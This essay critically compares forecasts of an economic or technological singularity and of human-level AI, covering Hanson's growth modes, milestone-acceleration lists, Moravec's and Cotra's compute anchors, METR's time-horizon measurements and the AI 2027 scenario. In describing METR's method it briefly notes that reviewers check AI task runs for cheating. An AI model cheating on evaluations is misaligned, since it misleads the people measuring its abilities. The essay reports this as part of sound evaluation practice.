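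The essay is dated 1 June 1998. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) told a mailing list that if history is a guide, the economy may move to a faster growth mode "within the next 50 years or so", with a doubling time between one month and four years. The two forecasts are a century apart because they extrapolate different quantities. Rising savings suggest gradual growth, while the record of past growth modes suggests a sudden jump. We can't tell from history alone which quantity to extrapolate.

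### What would cause the jump

The growth-mode calculation does not identify what the next mode will be. Hanson suggests that each mode may need an economy of some minimum size or density before it can start, which would explain why jumps follow similar amounts of growth. This explanation fits any technology equally well. He mentions nanotechnology and computers that replace most human labour only to show that growth as fast as the calculation projects is conceivable.

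The 1998 essay sets a demanding test for any technology that might cause a jump in growth. Investors start each project as soon as it looks barely worthwhile, so a technology can speed up the whole economy only if it raises the return on the worst project that anyone undertakes. Most technologies run into bottlenecks. For example, if generating electricity became almost free, consumers would save little at first, because most of their bill is for transporting it. Hanson thought at the time that no single technology, including computers, was likely to pass the test quickly.

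Hanson later described a mechanism for such a jump, which the growth-mode paper lacks. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated answer written when the text generator GPT-3 was in the news, he observes that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything that factories need, they could therefore double the economy every few months. But they can't make workers, and the number of people takes decades to double. Human-level AI that costs no more to rent than a human worker would remove that bottleneck. This argument doesn't rely on past jumps.

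Hanson's favoured form of such AI is brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of such copies, and in the same answer he guesses that emulations are a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first. He gives 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and is "pretty sure" it will not come within thirty years. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

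He expects a late date because impressive demonstrations have misled people in every decade since 1950 (one such demonstration led him to leave physics for AI research in 1983), and because AI earns a tiny and slowly rising share of world income. The small share is weak evidence if his theory is right. A new mode of growth starts as a small sector of the old economy and barely affects total growth until shortly before it takes over, so how fast the sector grows should matter much more than its size. He also gave this answer before several years of progress in language models.

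In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson adds that falling birth rates will probably shrink the world's population after a peak in about thirty years, and that innovation would then "grind to a halt" for perhaps many centuries. Cheap human-level AI could prevent this if it arrived before the population fell too far, but his median date for such AI is about a century after the peak. Together, his later views leave a real chance that the industrial era ends in a long stagnation instead of a jump, which a forecast based on averaging past growth modes cannot predict.

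### How much two transitions can show

Human history contains two of Hanson's transitions, to farming and to industry, and two cases establish little. If the logarithms of the speed-ups follow a normal distribution, a standard calculation gives a 95% prediction range for the next doubling time of about an hour and a half to seven years. The upper end means no speed-up at all. Adding the brain era as a third case narrows the range to between three and a half days and seven weeks. Nearly all the forecast's precision therefore comes from treating the growth of dinosaur and whale brains as an earlier stage of the process that produced farming and industry.

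The late date for industry is another problem. Hal Finney (2000), a programmer who read a draft, asked on a mailing list whether the old, farming economy could still be larger than the industrial one, as the draft implied. He also doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years, since share prices had taken 15 to 20 years to double for most of the century. Hanson replied that the world was still in the middle of the transition. In the May version, he accepts that much of today's non-farming economy must therefore count as part of the "old" mode.

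That reply can now be roughly checked. When two terms are equal, output in the flexible formula grows at the average of their rates, so growth in 2020 should have been about 5.5% a year and rising. Actual growth averaged 3.7% between 2000 and 2019, and adding about 0.7 points for DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods still leaves it below 5.5%. Hanson derives his two-week doubling time from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached.

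A defender could answer that industrialisation reached Britain, Japan and China at very different times, and that a world total blurs those separate jumps into one slow change. That explains the odd date well, but it also means that the 6.3 years may partly reflect poorer countries catching up, which happens only once. Replacing 6.3 years with the recent figure of about 19 would put the next doubling time at one to two months, so another jump of the usual size would still be extremely fast.

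Hanson tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and in his series it grew 37-fold. The flexible fit predicted only 22-fold growth because it put industry's takeover in 2060, forty years later than the fit to the full data did. Its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed, from 6.4 years to 6.3. Hanson inferred that the method estimates speeds more reliably than dates. But the test only covers growth within a mode that had already begun. A fair test of whether the method can predict the next jump would use only the hunting and farming data to predict industry, which would leave a single human transition to learn from.

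Taken literally, the plain sum also implies that industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at a level too low to measure, because Roodman describes every mode in the model as an exponential that has been running all along. If the industrial sector of 1903 is halved every 15 years back to the year 1, what remains is less than a billionth of a second of one person's work a year. Hanson's suggestion of a minimum size avoids this absurdity, because a mode can then begin when the economy is ready for it. But we don't know what size triggers the next mode, or whether one exists.

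Hanson replies to people who find the forecast too fantastic that it would have seemed just as fantastic before farming or industry. He is right that strangeness is a poor reason to dismiss it, but this gives no reason to expect a jump by any particular year. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, takes a similar position in *A note on historical economic growth*. He sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow a pattern in their timing or speed, but considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. He notes that it broadly agrees with the hyperbolic projection, since both imply a dramatic acceleration this century. He also thinks a history of jumps is enough to answer people who demand especially strong evidence that AI will transform the world this century because that would break a pattern of constant growth. The two past transitions do show that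 such a pattern can break, as it did when industry began after several thousand years of steady growth under farming, but they are too few to establish whether the next will come in 2067, in 2164 or not at all.

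## The view that the gaps between milestones shrink towards a date

Hanson had only two or three transitions to learn from. Forecasters who count milestones have twenty or thirty, because they start with the origin of life or even of the galaxy. One such list puts the origin of life 4 billion years before 2000, multicellular life 1 billion, the first stone tools 2.2 million, farming 11,000, printing about 540, steam power 225 and the transistor 50. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before, the gaps add up to a finite length of time, and the end of that time is a possible date for the singularity.

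The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber gives a simple example in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator in 1623. About two centuries later, Charles Babbage designed a program-controlled computer. The theory of computation and the first working program-controlled computers followed after another century, and the World Wide Web half a century after that, in 1990. If the waits keep halving, the next one will last 25 years and all the waits after 1990 will add up to 50 years, so infinitely many revolutions would have to happen before 2040. Schmidhuber expects the revolutions to converge between 2030 and 2040.

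In general, if the first gap is g years and each gap is a times shorter than the last, the total is

g + g/a + g/a² + … = g × a/(a − 1)

which for a = 2 is twice the first gap. The sum is finite because the gaps shrink by a fixed factor with every event. If they shrank by a fixed factor with every decade instead, they would never reach zero.

### The law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the argument famous, but his own law is of the second kind. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to make the next. DNA gave evolution a way to record its results, and computers help engineers design better computers. A process that works well also attracts more resources, which speeds it up further.

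Progress with each method follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. Kurzweil holds that a new method then takes over and begins its own S-curve from a higher level, so that progress across the whole series of methods keeps growing exponentially. His main example is computing, where he counts five such methods in the twentieth century. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Doubling every decade would give just under 15,000 years, but he believes the doubling is itself speeding up.

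This law gives no date for the singularity, because the gaps between breakthroughs shrink without reaching zero. A ten-year gap in 2000 would shrink to less than four days by 2100, and Kurzweil himself says that growth rates remain finite. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) sets the date in a chapter on computing power. Kurzweil uses the milestones as evidence that the acceleration is very old.

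The law also requires a new method to be ready whenever the old one is exhausted. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, objects that a chain of small S-curves usually forms one large S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil accepts that there are ultimate limits but doesn't expect anyone to approach them this century.

### Two lists and two dates

Kurzweil's milestone charts plot the age of each event against the time until the next one on logarithmic axes, and the points fall close to a straight line. One chart uses a list that Modis compiled. Modis (2012) explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that he collected 302 events from multiple timelines, looked for clusters and averaged the dates within each. This left 28 "canonical" milestones, from the big bang to the Internet.

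Modis acknowledges the weaknesses of his data. One timeline had no dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

At almost the same time, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a separate list of "biospheric revolutions", running from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov found that each phase was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and that at this rate the length of the phases would shrink to zero in 2004.

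Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted one formula to both lists. He divided one year by each gap to get a rate in milestones per year, and looked for the curve

rate = C / (T − t)^β

where t is the year and T is the date at which the rate becomes infinite. For Modis's list, C was 2.054, β was 1.003 and T was 2029. For Panov's, they were 1.886, 1.01 and 2027. Each fit accounted for 99.9% of the variation. So the milestones follow a hyperbola, and Korotayev points out that Kurzweil was wrong to call the pattern on his own chart exponential.

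With C rounded to 2 and β to 1, each gap takes up half the time left before 2029. The table starts the formula at 1461, Modis's date for the Renaissance. The last milestone in the right-hand column comes from a newer list in Modis's *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026).

| Formula | Modis's lists |
|---|---|
| 1745 | 1775, industrial revolution |
| 1887 | 1900, modern physics, electricity, cars |
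| 1958 | 1950, DNA, transistor, nuclear energy |
| 1994 | 1995, Internet |
| 2011 | 2023, AI, big data, social media |
| 2020 | |
| 2025 | |
| infinitely many more before 2029 | |

The formula fits the milestones well up to 1995. It predicts three more by the end of 2025, but Modis counts one. At the end of 2026, it implies a rate of about one new milestone a year, each comparable to the invention of farming.

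### Why almost any list seems to accelerate

People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, and Schmidhuber and Modis both raise this objection against their own work. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber suggests that individuals and history books may devote equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past. The last ten years would get as many entries as the ninety before them, and those as many as the nine hundred before that. A list made this way converges on the day its author wrote it, whatever happened in the past. Schmidhuber thinks this may be why every age has had prophets of an imminent end.

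In Modis's list, for example, a single milestone dated to 430 million years ago covers the Cambrian explosion and the first vertebrates, land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which are spread over some 200 million years. The twentieth century gets three milestones. If everything from electricity to the Internet were also grouped into one milestone, dated 1900, the last two gaps would be 125 years (1775 to 1900) and 123 years (1900 to 2023), so the acceleration would have stopped.

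Kurzweil's way of plotting the data makes a straight line almost inevitable. The next event on a list must have happened before the present, so the gap after an event can't be longer than the time since that event. Only old events can therefore have long gaps after them. Suppose someone picked 27 dates at random from ten billion years ago to five years ago, with every tenfold stretch of time equally likely to receive one. A fit to those dates would still typically account for about 97% of the variation, with an exponent near 1 and the gaps shrinking towards a date near the present.

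The real lists reach 99.9%, so their milestones are spaced more evenly than random ones. But picking out well-separated clusters on a logarithmic timeline, as Modis did, produces even spacing. The percentage is also high despite large errors, because the gaps range from billions of years to decades. After the first stone tools, for example, the formula predicts a gap of 1.07 million years, but the gap in the list is 1.65 million.

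Milestones also have no common unit of measurement. Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all his milestones are equally important, which makes the change inversely proportional to that time. Nobody has measured how much change writing or the Internet introduced. The calculation assigns more to the Internet because less time passed before the next milestone.

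The choice of events seems to have little effect on how smooth the curve is. Modis's older list puts the emergence of *Homo sapiens* 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire 325,000 years ago. His 2026 list reverses the order, with fire 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago, and a smooth curve fits that list too. The starting point matters more. *The Singularity in Big History* describes the formation of galaxies, stars and planets after the big bang as a slowing process, so if a list included more events from the early universe, the gaps between milestones would widen at first.

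If the pattern comes from memory, the date should fall near the author's own time, and it does.

| Author | Year of the calculation | Date of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | 1921, or 2025 |
| Grinchenko | 2001 | 1981 |
| Panov | 2003 | 2004 |
| Schmidhuber | 2007 | about 2040 |
| Modis, exponential fit | 2012 | about 2022 |
| Korotayev | 2018 | 2027 and 2029 |

Apart from Adams's fallback date, every date in the table is within 35 years of when it was calculated. Schmidhuber, born in 1963, remarks that he should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040. Believers in a real singularity would answer that somebody has to live near it, and that people notice the pattern only when it is well advanced. That is possible, which makes the dates poor evidence either way, because both explanations predict them.

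Modis answers the objection in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that a handful of supremely important events should be remembered. His forecasts also depend mostly on the six latest milestones, which span too short a period for anyone to have forgotten such an event. This is a fair reply to the worry about forgetting, but for recent centuries the worry is that the list includes too many events. In 2012 Modis described a woman telling him to add Facebook and wondered whether anyone would know what it was in a thousand years, but his fourteenth milestone now includes social media.

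### Modis's S-curve

Modis thinks the acceleration was real but is over. In 2012 he fitted two curves to the change per milestone. In the first, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the last. He calls this curve exponential, which is true only when time is counted in milestones. When time is counted in years, the change becomes infinite at a finite date, because the gaps between milestones shrink by a fixed factor. In the second curve, total change follows an S-curve, so the change per milestone rises to a peak and then falls.

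The S-curve fits slightly better, but Modis considers this a weak argument for it. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the same data could be the first half of an S-curve or a sequence ending in a singularity. The two curves differ much more in their forecasts. The exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. It had them arriving every six days by 2022, with infinite change within another year. The S-curve put them in 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515, and the fastest change in the mid-1990s.

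In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the milestones the exponential predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 did not appear. This is evidence against a convergence in the 2020s, though Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone.

His S-curve has also been inaccurate. He now dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential did. By his dates, the gap before it was 28 years, compared with 45 for the previous one, so the milestones are still coming faster, though not as fast as the hyperbola requires. In 2026 he fitted a new S-curve to a shorter list containing only human milestones. It peaks between the Internet and AI, and he expects the next milestone, a cluster of bioengineering, nanotechnology and similar fields, in about 2050. His estimate of the peak has moved later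 as time has passed, much as predicted dates for the singularity have.

### A turn towards slower change

Korotayev also doesn't expect an explosion, though he accepts that the milestones have followed a hyperbolic curve. World population followed the same kind of curve towards nearly the same year, 2027, but departed from it in the early 1970s. He expects the milestones to do the same, and interprets 2027 or 2029 as a sign that a long acceleration is giving way to a slowdown. Panov later studied the slowing of scientific and technological growth, and Sergey Grinchenko, who put the convergence at 1981, also treated the years after it as a period of deceleration. So most of the people who calculated a date from milestones don't think it marks an explosion.

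Milestones and population may move together because more people have more ideas. Korotayev reports calculations by Alexey Fomin showing that, during human history, population grew about 2.8-fold from one revolution to the next, while the gaps between revolutions shrank by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8. On a hyperbola, the time left before the end date is inversely proportional to population, so if a revolution comes whenever population has grown 2.8-fold, each wait must be 2.8 times shorter than the last. This match is the best argument that the milestones reflect something real.

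But this explanation also makes the milestones less useful for forecasting. If population growth produced the pattern, the milestones add little to what the population figures already show, and they should have stopped following the curve when population did. Population growth also can't explain why the same formula fits the billions of years before humans existed. Korotayev infers the slowdown from population and from other studies of economic and technological growth, not from the milestones, which his hyperbola fits almost perfectly.

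### How independent the lists are

Korotayev at first had serious doubts about the milestones and many complaints about how they were chosen and dated. He changed his mind because of the agreement between Modis's list and Panov's. Neither man knew of the other's work, and Korotayev found no source that both had used. Modis relied on works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works and nine were Russian translations. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date on both lists.

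This rules out copying, but Modis and Panov could still have shared a habit in how they chose events. Both made their lists within a few years of 2000 and used the periods that geologists and archaeologists had already defined, which get shorter towards the present. Modis lists ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, and Panov lists seven. Few of them correspond, yet the formula fits both lists equally well. This is easier to explain if the regularity comes from how people space the events they choose than if it comes from the events themselves.

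The two-year agreement on the date is also partly luck. Panov's method gave 2004 and Korotayev's gave 2027 for nearly the same events, so the choice of method alone can change the date by 23 years. Kurzweil's chart of canonical milestones is Modis's list without the big bang, so it doesn't provide a third independent estimate.

Lists compiled in earlier centuries would be a much better test. A list of great events compiled in 1800 should point to roughly the same date as one compiled in 2000 if the acceleration is real, but to the early nineteenth century if it appears only because people remember recent events better. Among these calculations, Adams's phases of history come closest to such a list, and the first date he calculated was twelve years after he was writing. But he had imposed his rule of square roots on the phases, so his result is only weak evidence that the acceleration comes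 from memory.

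## The view that computing and AI trends give the date

Kurzweil based his date of 2045 for the singularity on the falling price of computing. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion people together perform 10²⁶. He projected that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's purchases would have a billion times the power of all human brains. The choice of a billion as the threshold does not follow from the calculation. On the same projection, a year's purchases would match the power of all human brains in the early 2030s, which Kurzweil considered too soon to call a singularity.

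Forecasts based on technological trends have better data than forecasts based on history, because engineers recorded the speed and price of their machines, while the population in 10,000 BC has to be estimated. But forecasters still have to choose a threshold, and for decades they usually chose the computing power of a human brain.

### The price of a brain

In a 1998 article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave an unusually explicit estimate of the brain's computing power. He started with the retina, because he had spent years programming robots to see. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a program doing the retina's work would use about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as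 the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

Moravec estimated that a typical AI program in 1998 had about 500 million instructions a second to work with and needed 200,000 times more to match the brain, which is 17.6 doublings. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, computers reach that level after 26 years, in 2024. Doubling every year gives 2015, and doubling every two years gives 2033. Moravec himself expected cheap machines to have enough power in the 2020s.

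A large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power has little effect on this date. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Moravec thought, computers need another 3.3 doublings to match it, or five more years. Kurzweil's estimate is a hundred times Moravec's and adds only ten years.

In 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge relied on the same steady progress in hardware, though he did no such calculation. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

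The hardware Moravec predicted arrived roughly on time. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022 for $1,599 does about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second. Kurzweil had predicted in 2001 that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ by about 2023. Per dollar, the card delivers about 1/400 of that, or about 1/50 if we count the lower-precision arithmetic that AI programs can use. The research group Epoch AI found that graphics chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, $1,000 will not buy Kurzweil's 10²⁶ until the 2120s.

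The forecast dates for machine intelligence look better than the price forecasts. Vinge's thirty-year forecast expired in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, but his outer limit of 2030 has not passed. Kurzweil expects a machine to pass for a human in conversation under strict conditions in 2029, which is also still ahead. Several people who run AI laboratories now give dates close to these.

That agreement is weaker support for the method than it seems. Computing became cheaper much more slowly than Kurzweil expected, and AI advanced anyway because companies spent far more on it and found more efficient algorithms, neither of which is part of his curve. No one has made a home computer match a person, even one that runs Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions a second. The best AI systems run in large data centres, and producing one takes far more computing than running it.

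### Biological anchors

An AI system gains its abilities through training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers as they process vast numbers of examples. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and when someone could afford that much. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, compared training with several natural processes and gave each comparison, or anchor, a weight.

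The smallest anchor assumes that training an AI takes as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations in total. Three middle anchors, which together received 65% of the weight, extrapolate from how much data artificial networks of different sizes need. They range from roughly 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ operations, depending on how long the AI must act before it gets feedback on its performance.

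The largest anchor estimates all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution. Animals with nervous systems have existed for about a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. Suppose that 10²¹ of them were alive at a typical moment, and that most were about as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ operations a second. Multiplying these gives very roughly 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave this anchor 10% of the weight. It serves as a cautious upper estimate, since evolution produced human intelligence through a blind search with that much computation, and engineers should be able to search more cleverly. It could still be too low, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world those animals lived in.

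Cotra then projected cheaper chips, better algorithms and rising budgets. The year with even odds came out at about 2050.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is twenty times the figure for a human lifetime, but GPT-4 did not cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra had expected the raw lifetime figure to be too low and gave that anchor a weight of only 5%.

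The evolution anchor is much further off. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) report in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the computation used in the largest training runs doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, a run would reach the anchor's 10⁴¹ operations in about 2047. But if the 2023 run cost $100 million and computing halves in price every two years, the 2047 run would cost about a million times what the world produces in a year. Growth in spending therefore has to slow long before then, which is why Cotra capped spending at a small share of national income.

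Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the amount of computation a brain uses is a poor guide to how much a machine needs, since the machine may use computation in a completely different way. Cotra's anchors partly allow for this by spanning seventeen powers of ten, but the resulting date near 2050 depends largely on how they are weighted.

Cotra has since moved her dates much earlier. In 2022 she put her median at 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar to AI that could take over AI research. She now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as writing in November 2026 that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". By "naively" she meant that this was the result of a simple extrapolation, which needn't be her own median.

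### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known trend tracks what AI can do, unlike the brain comparisons, which concern what goes into it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring an AI by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can mark automatically. Training a simple image classifier, for example, takes them about 45 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the set, with about four human attempts at each. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which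 reduces the effect of one very slow person. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR used an expert's estimate.

Each AI then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. For each AI, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α measures the AI's general ability and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is the t at which log₂(t) equals α/β.

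For example, an AI with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 has, on this curve, an 86% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 65% for a one-hour task and 35% for a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 80%, is about 24 minutes.

These percentages average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and varies from run to run on the rest.

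A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works alone. AIs usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it well. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons.

### Extending the trend

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues had found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR introduced a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and used it to estimate that the horizon had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023.

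The table extends both rates from Opus 4.6. A working month is 167 hours and a working year 2,000.

| Length of task | Doublings needed from 12 hours | Date at 7 months each | Date at 4.3 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.8 | April 2028 | June 2027 |
| One year | 7.4 | May 2030 | September 2028 |

These dates are for success half the time. The best horizons for 80% success were only about an hour in early 2026. Reaching the same lengths at 80% takes another 3.6 doublings, which adds 15 to 25 months.

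The slower rate predicted too little progress in one short test. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about two hours. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best AI to about five hours by February 2026, less than half of what METR measured. But a single system can be ahead of the trend by luck, and the horizons of recent systems are uncertain. A correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lowered some of them by up to 20%.

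The uncertainty grew much larger with Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% range from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, so uncertainty about the starting point alone shifts any extrapolated date by a year or more.

METR was running out of difficult tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of the 31 that take at least eight hours. The short tasks no longer helped. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post, points out that Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of under four minutes. The post also asks why METR didn't pay for longer tasks. A METR researcher replied that such tasks are hard to design even with enough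 money, and that AI had partly mastered one new set while METR was still helping to build it. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the original series stopped with Mythos.

Six months later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new measurements using longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the systems did worse on the judgement tasks. When asked to design new tests of AI, the systems produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and people were better than them at scoring philosophical arguments.

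O'Neill and colleagues extend the seven-month trend to 2030 and conclude that AI will be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4. But the trend implies only that AI will be able to complete software tasks about 5,000 times longer than those GPT-4 can. How much more capable that makes an AI depends on what else it can do, which automatically marked software tasks can't measure. There are separate disputes over whether METR's curve is the right one to fit and how closely its tasks resemble real work.

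### How *AI 2027* turned trends into a scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. They extended METR's trend and estimated that AI would be able to do all of a company's programming by about March 2027. They then estimated how much such an AI would speed up further AI research. In the story, that research produces superintelligence by the end of 2027.

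When the group began writing the scenario, its dates were close to the median forecast of only one author, Kokotajlo. His co-author Eli Lifland, whose own median was later, explains this in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

*AI 2027* included many numerical predictions that could be checked later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on these was about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. Progress on the METR trend almost exactly matched the pace in the authors' original model, but it was only 66% of the pace shown on a graph they had published with the model, because the graph contained an error.

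Lifland and Kokotajlo turned this grade into a new date by lengthening the story's timeline. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32, ending in late 2027, and the end of the story moves from December 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, they moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The method assumes that events are following the scenario's path at a different speed. This assumption is easier to defend for revenue and test scores than for the later part of the scenario, where AI does the research, because nothing that happened in 2025 could test that part.

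Less than two months later, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all of its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 as he had assumed. Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

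If the 80% horizon grows exponentially at a constant rate from one hour in February 2026, it reaches three working years in late 2031 under Kokotajlo's old assumptions, and one working year in autumn 2029 under his new ones. Both dates are more than a year later than his medians. His model gives earlier dates because it allows the doublings to speed up, and METR's past data provide little evidence for or against that assumption.

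By the summer, the AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in time horizons. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group acknowledged that it didn't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It gave more weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the group assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

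Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. But the present uplift is uncertain. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR experiment, was 1.04, while Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4. With his other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 would give spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 would give autumn 2027.

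Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts from time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave him nearly the same date. The forecasts are less independent than they look, because he chose the inputs to all of them, and the group said that its existing views might have influenced its choices. The group also said its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

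When the group graded *AI 2027* again, it found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. According to Mother Jones, Kokotajlo wrote in November that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all". That month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered this several months ahead of the scenario. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws the opposite conclusion from the companies' records of everyday work. One such record, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), shows that agents at the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23%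 in March.

### What forecasters and laboratory leaders expect

The dates from the milestone lists stayed near their writers' lifetimes, whenever the lists were written. Recent forecasts of human-level AI have instead moved earlier. O'Neill and colleagues report that on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 in April 2026. The expected wait fell from 42 years to six in only six years. Forecasters who had expected this progress would not have needed to move their dates by thirty years.

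Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has also changed his forecast. A table in *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard of another forecast, lists him at about a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. In October 2026, *'It's Soon'* in The Free Press Journal reported that he expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

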